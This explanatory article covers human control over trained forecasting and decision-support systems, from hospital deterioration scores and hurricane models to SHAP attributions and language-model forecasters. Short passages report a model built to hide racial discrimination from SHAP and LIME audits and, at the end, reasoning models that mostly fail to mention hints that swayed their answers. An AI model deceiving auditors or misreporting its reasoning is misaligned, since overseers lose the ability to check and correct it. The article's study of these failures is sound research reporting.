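# Human control over AI forecasting and decision support

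## What changes when a forecasting system is trained instead of programmed

Human control over AI forecasting and decision support is people's ability to understand a machine's forecast, overrule it, and answer for the decision that follows. A forecast is a stated value or probability for something not yet known, such as a storm's track or a borrower's default. Decision support is a broader term for any system whose output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, informs a decision that a person formally makes. Hospitals, courts, lenders, weather services and governments all use such systems, and a growing share of these systems are trained rather than programmed. People wrote the steps that a programmed system follows from input to output, and other people can read them. A trained system's behaviour depends instead on parameters, which are numbers that a computer adjusted automatically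 to fit data.

The difference between programmed and trained systems is easiest to see when both do the same job, such as predicting which hospital patients will deteriorate. Up to 5% of patients do so during their stay, and ward staff want to identify them early enough to act.

### One task, done twice

British hospitals use a written rule for this. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) tells a nurse to take a few routine readings, look up the points for each on a chart, and add them. An imaginary patient might come out like this:

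| Sign | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review by a clinician, and 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. This patient would have scored 7 with a pulse of 111. Anyone with the chart can work that out, and can object that one beat per minute should not matter so much. A committee set the points using an analysis of patient data, the normal ranges in older scores, and discussion. Data played a part even here, but people decided every number and published it. They also told staff that concern about a patient should always override the score when a professional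 wants to escalate care.

In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the same task. They used the records of 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals, with 97 variables per patient, to train it to forecast death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The nurse sees a score between 0 and 100 but has no chart to look it up on.

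### What people choose, and what nobody writes down

People still make large choices when they build such a model, starting with the data. Doctors tend to order some blood tests only when a patient already worries them, so a result on file partly reflects the doctor's concern. Churpek and colleagues stopped using each result after 24 hours. They also chose which outcome to forecast. Transfer to intensive care depends on a doctor's judgement and presumably on a free bed, so the model partly forecasts what hospital staff will do.

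The team's measure of success was the AUROC, which they tuned the model to maximise. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked case that ended in deterioration gets a higher score than a randomly picked case that did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores affects it. Finally, the team chose gradient-boosted trees as the model's architecture, or general form.

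From there the fitting is automatic. Gradient boosting starts with the same crude forecast for everyone and measures the errors. It then builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions about the variables, to reduce those errors. It keeps adding trees, each built to reduce the error that remains. The algorithm chooses the questions and cut-offs by searching through the data.

The newer systems described below usually use neural networks, which have a fixed number of parameters, and training adjusts each one slightly. Suppose a model has a single parameter w and forecasts p = w × x. For one patient x is 0.5 and w starts at 0.6, so the forecast is 0.3. The patient deteriorates, so the outcome y is 1 and the squared error (p − y)² is 0.49. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2(p − y)x = −0.7, so a larger w would reduce the error. Training moves w a small step against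 the slope. If the step is a tenth of the slope, w rises to 0.67, the forecast rises to 0.335 and the error falls to 0.44. In a large network, training does this repeatedly for millions or billions of parameters at once.

Nobody writes the steps from input to output in either procedure. The Council of Europe similarly says that in machine learning, part of the sequence of steps is learnt instead of defined in advance. Churpek and colleagues can rank their 97 variables by influence (the highest breathing rate in the previous 24 hours came top), and someone with enough patience could follow one case through every tree. An earlier version of eCART, which *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* tested on obstetric patients, had thousands of trees. Following a case through them would give a correct list of steps, but no clinician's reason for any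 of them.

Replacing a legible written rule with a trained system improves accuracy in some cases but not in others. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut. eCART, a trained score, had an AUROC of 0.895, and NEWS, which can be calculated by hand, had 0.829. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary trained score and the most widely available of its type, had 0.808. Some of the researchers work for AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, so its lead deserves some caution. The comparison between NEWS and the Epic score is more useful, because it shows that a hospital cannot assume it will gain accuracy by giving up a rule its staff can read.

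### Four kinds of trained system

Statistical risk scores, such as eCART, take a record about a single person or case and return a number for one outcome that the builders chose in advance. Lenders use them to predict default, and courts use them to predict rearrest.

Learned weather models take the current temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities on a global grid and predict their values some hours ahead. Feeding the predictions back into the model extends the forecast to days. Older weather programs calculate forecasts by solving physical equations, whereas a learned model's parameters come from training on decades of past weather data. Forecasters now use learned models to predict hurricane tracks, among other things.

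Language-model forecasters take a question in ordinary words and return a probability, usually with written reasons and sources. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch in July 2026 whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes, cost $8, and came with an argument and 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. The Hindustan Times noted in September that, unlike narrow forecasters, these systems are not trained specifically on data about the question at hand. Each consists of a general language model inside a written program that steers its research. The best now rival superforecasters, people with some of the best measured records at forecasting world events.

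Decision models are the newest kind. The company TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and by October a community index listed more than 170, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The input is a text or a set of data fields, together with questions in a fixed format. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists three formats: a yes/no question, a choice among up to 255 options, and a position on a scale of two to ten described levels. The model returns a probability for each answer but no text, so it gives no reasons. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a user can change the task by changing the question and the permitted answers, without changing the model's parameters. eCART's builders chose the target and could test it before any hospital used it, whereas the target of a decision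 model is chosen by whoever types the question, possibly a minute before acting on the answer.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If colds do halve by 2040, that will not show that the 7% forecast was wrong, because events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. A forecaster's probabilities have to be checked against many events. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen.

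The usual overall mark is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. Here are five forecasts of deterioration:

| Patient | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
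| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.56, and dividing by five gives 0.112. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, which *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses as the benchmark for knowing nothing. Squaring penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. In an example from *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), two models give an event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. Both lean towards yes, but if the event doesn't happen, the first gets a penalty of 0.30 and the second 0.90.

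The score also rewards honest reporting. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so reporting anything other than q gives a worse score on average. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The argument assumes that the forecast does not affect the event.

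*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a good Brier score does not guarantee calibration. Suppose a model gives half of all patients a probability of 90% and the other half 10%, while the true rates are 80% and 20%. Its Brier score is 0.17, only slightly worse than the 0.16 it would get by forecasting the true rates. But a doctor who reserves a risky treatment for patients above 85% would give it to half of the patients, even though none of them qualify at the true rates.

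Researchers therefore measure calibration separately, by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured this gap for fourteen decision models that had to pick the better of two texts. The average gap ranged from 1.9 percentage points for Jev to 13.2 for the worst model. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites work in which Jev's confidence stayed high when the input contained nothing relevant to the answer. Both findings can be true because a model's calibration depends on the setting, so a good result on one set of questions does not show that the model is well calibrated on another.

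eCART illustrates the hazard in a number that looks like a probability. A score of 97 does not mean a 97% risk. In the test by Churpek and colleagues at 21 hospitals, deterioration followed within 24 hours after 14.2% of the scores of 97 or more. In the Connecticut comparison the figure was 23.3%, though the two teams sampled their observations differently, which may explain part of the gap. Tuning for rank order had produced a score that sorts patients well, and a nurse who read it as a percentage would be badly wrong.

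### How much people hand over

Somebody has to decide what action to attach to a probability, and choosing the cut-off is already part of that decision. Deußer and colleagues found that, with a cut-off of 50%, Jev caught only half of a set of malicious instructions hidden in text, although it ranked them almost perfectly.

People can have more or less control over the action that follows a forecast. On a hospital ward, a doctor might open the deterioration score only when she wants it. With less human control, the software might call the critical care team unless a nurse cancels the call. With less still, it might page the team at once, and a doctor would review the calls the next morning. The last step is to drop the review. Engineers have described such scales for decades. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) summarises the best known,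 Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which run from a human who makes and carries out every decision to a computer that acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to.

How much people delegate to a system is separate from how engineers built it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, issued welfare debts with little human checking, though it used a written formula for averaging income rather than a trained model.

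A system's place on the ladder also doesn't fully show who is in charge. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, found that they may hand over the execution of a task and still want the authority to approve, review or override it. People can also have formal authority without real control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) includes a level at which the user only approves consequential actions, and lists how to keep those approvals meaningful as an open question. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a doctor who used to look for sick patients now looks at alerts, which takes a different skill.

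### The three powers, and Wiener's warning

People understand a forecast, in the sense that matters for control, when they can tell why the system gave it well enough to notice when it has gone wrong. Opacity means that they cannot do this. Overruling a forecast means deciding against it, which requires permission, time and some reason to think it is mistaken. Answering for the decision means giving the affected person reasons, accepting blame where it is due and correcting the error.

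A person can have one of these powers without the others. A doctor may reject an eCART alert without knowing what produced it, and an official may have to defend a decision that her office gave her no practical way to change. But the powers support one another. Unlike a nurse who is shown only a score of 97, a nurse with the NEWS chart can see that a high score comes from, say, a temperature reading she distrusts. That gives her a reason to overrule the score and something to tell the family.

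The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can produce things that people did not put in, so their makers cannot always step in and change their course. His example was a checkers program that stopped from time to time to work out which weighting of the factors in the game best matched the games it had won, then played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. People had supplied the factors, much as Churpek's team supplied 97 variables, but the program set the weights. Designers who work this way lose track of many of the steps by which the machine reaches a result.

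Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they could understand it too late. A machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, and criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He also thought an off switch would not be enough, because operators need to know in time that they should use it. He compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are.

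The argument is stronger for some systems than for others. In Churpek's test, half of the high-risk eCART alerts that preceded a deterioration came at least five hours before it, which is long enough for a doctor to walk to the bed and examine the patient, though she isn't given the reason for the alert. Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests in five and a quarter hours. A person who spent ten seconds on each answer would need about 24 working weeks to read them all.

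## Why a trained model's forecast is hard to understand

People can fail to understand a forecast for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others. The sociologist Jenna Burrell described three in a 2016 paper, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*. The simplest is that a company keeps the workings of its system secret, as companies often do with proprietary scores. The second is that most people lack the expertise to read code, even when it is published. The third is that a trained model combines so many numbers, in such an unfamiliar way, that even an expert with full access cannot follow the computation.

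A model's scale can make its forecast hard to understand even after the developer discloses the code and the hospital using it hires someone who can read it. One of Burrell's examples was a spam filter that gives each word a weight. Anyone can print the weights, but people don't recognise a scam letter by adding up small contributions from many separate words.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, distinguishes three things to understand about a program: the algorithm, which is the general rule it follows; the code that puts the rule into practice; and the run, which is what happened on one occasion with one machine and one set of data. A programmer may know that a payroll program averages people's income and still miss a typing error in the code. Someone who has checked every line may not know that last night's run read a corrupted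 file. A nurse using the NEWS chart understands all three, because she knows the rule, has the chart in front of her and did the sum herself.

### Why the parameters are not a reason

When a forecaster says that a storm will turn east because a trough of low pressure will steer it, the forecaster is giving one factor as the reason, in terms that other forecasters use. A colleague can check that reason by looking for the trough. The reason also implies that a weaker trough would leave the storm further west.

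A list of parameters does none of this, even for a toy network with two inputs, a and b, and two internal units. Each unit works out a sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not:

forecast = 3 × max(0, a − b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

Here is what happens when a rises by 0.1 from three different starting points:

| a | b | Forecast | Forecast after a rises | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
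| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Every parameter is visible, but the input *a* has no single effect on the forecast. Its effect depends on which units are active, and that depends on both inputs. In NEWS, by contrast, a fast pulse adds the same number of points whatever the patient's temperature.

A patient reader can still understand a toy model with two units. Two units can be on or off in four combinations, but fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* describes a weather model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead at a time, on a grid spaced a quarter of a degree apart, or about a million points. A five-day forecast takes twenty such steps, and a reader would not find a line about a trough anywhere in the arithmetic.

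### Two ways to forecast a hurricane

The US National Hurricane Center used that model, one of Google DeepMind's, in 2025. Every six hours, the Center's specialists write an official forecast of each storm's track and intensity (its strongest sustained wind). They draw on many models, most of which used to be based on physics or simple statistics.

The equations in a physics-based model describe the motion of air, and each term stands for something in the atmosphere. One term gives the acceleration of air towards low pressure, which equals the pressure difference divided by both the distance and the density of the air. If pressure falls by 200 pascals over 100 km and the density is 1.2 kg per cubic metre, the acceleration is 0.0017 metres per second squared. Over an hour that adds about 6 metres per second of wind, ignoring friction and the Earth's rotation. These models are not fully readable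 either, since they use approximations for thunderstorms too small for the grid, and nobody follows a whole run by hand. In Creel's terms, forecasters understand the algorithm well but a given run only in part.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext has no such equations. *WeatherNext* (2026) says the company trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract. WeatherNext produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can get many slightly different runs, 50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If 40 of 50 runs bring a storm ashore at Category 5, the top of the wind scale, that suggests an 80% chance of such a landfall. The percentage shows how far the runs agree but doesn't explain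 the result.

In August 2026 the company published the code and parameters of the 2025 model, which ended the secrecy around it. Yet Google DeepMind calls it an open research question how the models forecast so accurately from data on a 28 km grid, when high resolution had seemed the key to forecasting intensity. The company's own engineers can hardly lack expertise, so only the opacity of scale is left to explain why they don't know. Newer versions can also be kept secret, and the August release did not include WeatherNext 3, the newest model by October.

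### What the model got right in 2025

The case for using such a model rests on its errors. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measured the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position. These are the average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, converted to kilometres:

| Forecast | 24 hours ahead | 72 hours ahead | 120 hours ahead |
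|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind model | 49 | 123 | 321 |
| Official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 |
| European physics-based model | 70 | 190 | 323 |
| American physics-based model (GFS) | 85 | 238 | 671 |
| Number of forecasts compared | 170 | 103 | 59 |

A simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and the typical behavior of past storms was off by 544 km at 72 hours. The error was 77% smaller for DeepMind's model and 72% smaller for the official forecast. At five days, the official forecast was slightly better than the model. The two tied on intensity at 72 hours, with an average error of 14.6 knots. The comparison covers at most eleven storms because the model was not available for the season's first two.

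The specialists had to decide whether to act on the model when Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026), the model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall five days ahead, and nearly 100% three days ahead. The Center forecast that Melissa would reach Category 5 while it was still a Category 1 hurricane, a jump its forecasters had never predicted before, and gave Jamaica almost three days' notice. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin's *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* credits AI ensembles and better regional physics-based models with giving forecasters the confidence to make such forecasts.

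The specialists could not explain DeepMind's model, but they used it and improved on its intensity forecasts for Hurricane Melissa. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than any model's up to four days ahead, while DeepMind's model did best on the track.

### The decision on Isaias

A year later the Center relied on the model more heavily. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* describes how the Center kept its official forecast close to DeepMind's from its first advisory, issued on Tuesday 6 October 2026, before the storm had a name. It predicted a Category 2 hurricane. Many physics-based models were shifting between different forecasts, and they generally showed a weaker storm on a different track.

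Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that three days before landfall, the European and American physics-based models predicted Isaias would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi. The hurricane hit near Destin, Florida, on 9 October, killed at least four people and cut power to more than 670,000 customers. DeepMind says its model's projected landfall stayed within 60 km of the correct location for three days. If that model had been wrong and the physics-based models right, people further west would have lost time to prepare.

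Forecasters had several things to check before they took that risk, including whether other models agreed. Other AI models also forecast that the storm would go east, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it may seem. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that most AI models learn from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather, so they may share mistakes. He values using learned and physics-based models together because they make different kinds of error. The two types of model disagreed about Isaias, and the specialists had to choose between them.

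Another check was consistency from one run to the next. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told KSL that the AI models had been steadier than the physics-based ones. Steadiness helps people plan an evacuation, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because a model can repeat the same wrong forecast. The record of past errors was better evidence. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September DeepMind's model had also beaten the official 2026 track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific.

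Forecasters also knew something about the training data, because the Center had helped Google train the model on its "best tracks", the positions and wind speeds that specialists settle on after a storm is over. Brennan thinks this partly explains why the model forecasts intensity better than earlier AI models, whose builders used large-scale data that were not specific to hurricanes. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts did very well on track in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models persistently underestimate storm intensity. Forecasters who know what data a model was trained on can therefore explain some of its recurring errors,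 even if they can't explain how it produced a particular forecast.

The forecasters couldn't tell from these checks why the model predicted that Isaias would go to Florida. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that forecasters don't know why such a model is right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this made him uncomfortable. Franklin told Freedman in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the model isn't tied to physics, so it can produce almost any answer that past data seem to support. This makes it harder for a forecaster to judge whether a surprising answer is reliable.

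The same model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific, Brennan said, and the official forecast of Isaias's intensity was 20–40% more accurate than the model's. Forecasters can use a model's good record to estimate roughly how often to expect a failure like Simon's, but not to predict which storm it will get wrong next.

### What forecasters want to know

Forecasters disagree about how much understanding they need. Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022 for *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). Each forecaster saw one of two unfamiliar AI tools, one that forecasts large hail and one that forecasts the type of thunderstorm. They rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read information on six of its features while thinking aloud, and then rated it again.

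The tool's past accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, and an explanation of the technique raised it for 13. One forecaster said that if a model did well, "I don't need to know what was in it". Another refused to trust a black box before understanding it and seeing it in action, but added that the inner workings mattered less once trust was established. In a survey before the interviews, all 16 had said that knowing why a new tool works or fails is essential or useful when learning it.

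These answers show what makes forecasters feel confident, but the same things do not always make a forecast reliable. Learning who had built the tool raised trust for 11 of them, though a developer's good reputation is weak evidence that a particular hail forecast is right. The sample was small, and none of the tools forecast hurricanes.

Norwegian forecasters gave more demanding conditions. For *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 50 forecasters and asked those in Bergen and Oslo what it would take to trust AI forecasts as much as traditional ones. They wanted physically realistic output and accuracy at least equal to that of existing models, including in extreme weather. They also wanted information about the training data and at least 6–12 months of running both kinds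 of model side by side.

The Hurricane Center moved faster than that, and began using AI models in operations in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. It had used them in live forecasting for about four months when Melissa formed, and for more than fifteen months by the time of Isaias.

### Looking inside a weather model

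Researchers can learn something about an opaque model by giving it artificial weather and comparing its response with theory. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, in the 2024 paper *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They added a patch of heating over the tropics, for example, and introduced a disturbance that could grow into a hurricane. The model responded much as atmospheric physics would predict. But Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that tiny changes to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions did not grow as quickly at first as they do in the real atmosphere.

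Tests like these don't examine what happens inside the model. In a 2025 paper, *Towards Mechanistic Understanding in a Data-Driven Weather Model*, Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette looked inside GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model. At each stage of a forecast, GraphCast holds long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large set. They then looked at the weather when each feature was active. Some features matched tropical cyclones, and others matched atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), the seasons or the extent of sea ice.

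A match could be a coincidence, so researchers also changed the strength of a cyclone feature during a forecast. The predicted hurricanes changed in physically sensible ways, which is good evidence that GraphCast uses something like the idea of a cyclone.

It still explains only a small part of any forecast. A specialist looking at Isaias would want to know which features pushed the track towards Florida and how they interacted over twelve six-hour steps. A list of recognisable features does not explain how they combine to produce a forecast. Attribution methods, which score how much each input mattered, also have problems. Hogsett said in the National Weather Service interview that research into why the models produce their answers was still under way, and he expected a fuller account in a few years.

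### Whether accuracy is enough

Forecasters who can't learn the reasons for a model's forecast can refuse to use the model or rely on its track record. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin came close to recommending refusal in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well, and that a readable one usually can when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. In one of the paper's examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, used by American courts. People can also spot a wrong entry in the data more easily when they can read the model.

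Hospital scores give Rudin some support, since NEWS outperformed the proprietary Epic score, although eCART outperformed both. For hurricanes, whether Rudin's rule favours a physics-based model depends on how far ahead the forecast is. The European physics-based model is the closest thing to a readable alternative to DeepMind's learned model. At three days, its average error in the Atlantic was 54% larger than DeepMind's, so the rule would allow the learned model there. At five days, their average errors were within 3 km of each other, so the rule would favour the physics-based model, though this comparison covers only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, the learned model was still much more accurate at five days. Having readable equations also did not prevent the physics-based models from doing badly on Isaias, where their track errors were more than double their five-year average.

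Rudin could reply that an equally accurate readable model might be possible, and that nobody has tried hard enough to build it. DeepMind's surprising success with coarse data gives this some support, because it suggests that the records contain patterns researchers could find and write down. But when a storm is three days offshore, a forecaster has to choose among existing models.

The philosopher Alex John London took the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, also published in 2019. He argued that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, tested accuracy for a specific use matters more than an explanation, because an explanation can be persuasive but false. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder though how it works is still unsettled, but trials show that both drugs work.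 Medicine has also abandoned many treatments that had a convincing theory behind them.

Hurricane forecasting suits this argument unusually well because the storm's actual path is known within days and the Center scores every forecast. But the comparison with drugs fails in one respect, because lithium stays the same from year to year, while Lowry told KJZZ that developers can update AI models in months or even weeks. A season of good forecasts from the 2025 model is therefore only indirect evidence about its successor. The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to be right or wrong together, unlike the results of separate patients in a trial. London's position therefore supports using the model, provided that forecasters test each new version and keep scoring it.

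Another argument, made by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues in the 2019 paper *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?*, is that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. They pointed out that nobody can read an expert's brain, so we settle for the reasons the expert offers. Those reasons can be wrong. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings but attributed their choice to the quality of the fabric.

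Hurricane specialists are partly opaque in this sense. One forecaster told Cains and colleagues about building up a mental library of which model does best in which situation, and nobody could write all of it down. The Center responds by publishing its specialists' errors in the same tables as the models' errors, so it already holds both to the same standard on accuracy.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do justify asking more of algorithms than of people. The hurricane case offers two reasons. A colleague can ask a specialist what would change the forecast, then watch for it in the aircraft and satellite data. And a fault in a widely used model can affect every forecast based on it, whereas a specialist's blind spot affects the shifts that person works. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models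 into one forecast. When one of those aids now agrees with DeepMind's model, that is partly because the model is one of its inputs.

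## Whether explanations show how a forecast was reached

Organisations that use an opaque model can add software that explains each output, or choose a system that writes out its own reasons. A lender can then tell an applicant that missed payments counted most, and a language-model forecaster can list its arguments and sources. These explanations are much easier to read than a list of parameters, but they can leave out or misstate what produced the forecast.

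### Dividing a score among its inputs

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its features, or input variables. One of the most widely used, SHAP, is based on a method the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to trained models in 2017. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference between a case's score and a baseline score as the winnings.

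Each feature's share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S is a group of features that excludes feature i. The score v(S) uses the applicant's own values for the features in S and baseline values for the rest. The sum runs over every possible S.

Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default, in per cent, from two features: m, the payments missed in the past year, and d, debts measured in months of income. More than two missed payments count as two:

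risk = 4 + 5 × min(m, 2) + d + min(m, 2) × d

An applicant with three missed payments and four months of debt has a risk of 26%. Someone with neither has a risk of 4%, which leaves a difference of 22 percentage points to divide between the missed payments and the debt.

| Values taken from the applicant | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Missed payments only | 14% |
| Debt only | 8% |
| Both | 26% |

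Two features can be added in two orders, and each feature's share is the average of what it contributes in each. Missed payments contribute 10 points if they are added first and 18 if they are added second, so their share is 14. Debt contributes 4 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so its share is 8. The shares add up to 22, the total for both features. Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, which include adding up to the total and giving nothing to a feature that never changes the score.

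The calculation is harder in real models. eCART's 97 variables form 2⁹⁷ possible groups, so software has to use shortcuts or samples. It also has to fill in the variables missing from each group, often with values from other records, which can produce a record that no real patient could have. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in 2020. They built a model that discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless feature when a record looked artificial. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, often attributed the model's predictions to the harmless feature.

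### The disagreement problem

Another common approach is to measure how much the score would change if one input changed slightly. For the same applicant, one fewer missed payment would change nothing, because two count the same as three. One month less of debt would cut the risk to 23%. Debt is therefore the only reason according to this sensitivity test, even though missed payments are the main reason according to Shapley values.

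Shapley values can also change with the baseline. Suppose the lender compares applicants with its typical customer, who has missed two payments, owes one month's income and has a risk of 17%. Our applicant is 9 percentage points riskier, and the Shapley values now attribute all 9 points to debt.

These calculations are all correct. The original Shapley values show why the applicant looks riskier than someone with a clean record, and the sensitivity test shows which small change would help now. But an applicant who is told only "missed payments" might spend months getting one wrongly recorded payment removed, and the score would not change.

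Different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper, for which they compared six methods and interviewed 25 data scientists. Most of the data scientists had seen such conflicts at work and had no principled way to resolve them. A lender that picks the method and the baseline therefore has some choice over which reason it gives an applicant.

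### Four reasons for 7%

Language-model forecasters can explain their forecasts in prose. FutureSearch's system gave Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, four reasons for giving US colds only a 7% chance of halving by 2040. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine research have failed. The team behind the project that prompted the question expects to need at least five to seven years before it can sell anything. People may not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness. And the United States does not routinely count colds, so a halving might be impossible to show.

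A reader can check much of this by looking up the number of viruses, reading the project's published plan, and finding out whether a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant fall in infections. But checking all 212 sources at five minutes each would take almost 18 hours.

She can't check how the system got from its reasons to the number. The system described a chain of requirements that must all be met, but its explanation gave no probability for any of them. If four independent requirements each have a 51% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is 7%. If each has a 62% chance, it is 15%. Describing the biology as "brutal" and the expected use of sprays as "low" fits either set of figures. The explanation also doesn't show how much the system lowered its forecast to account for the possibility that colds could halve without anyone being able to prove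 it.

Preseen gave a similar forecast of 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement is stronger evidence for the number than for the reasons, because forecasters can reach similar numbers through different reasoning. It is limited evidence even for the number, since the two AI systems may have read the same sources or run on similar language models. A system that found a market price and stayed close to it could have written the same four reasons.

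### Planting a cause and looking for it

Nobody knows what caused most of a model's answers, so researchers test its explanations by introducing a cause themselves. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

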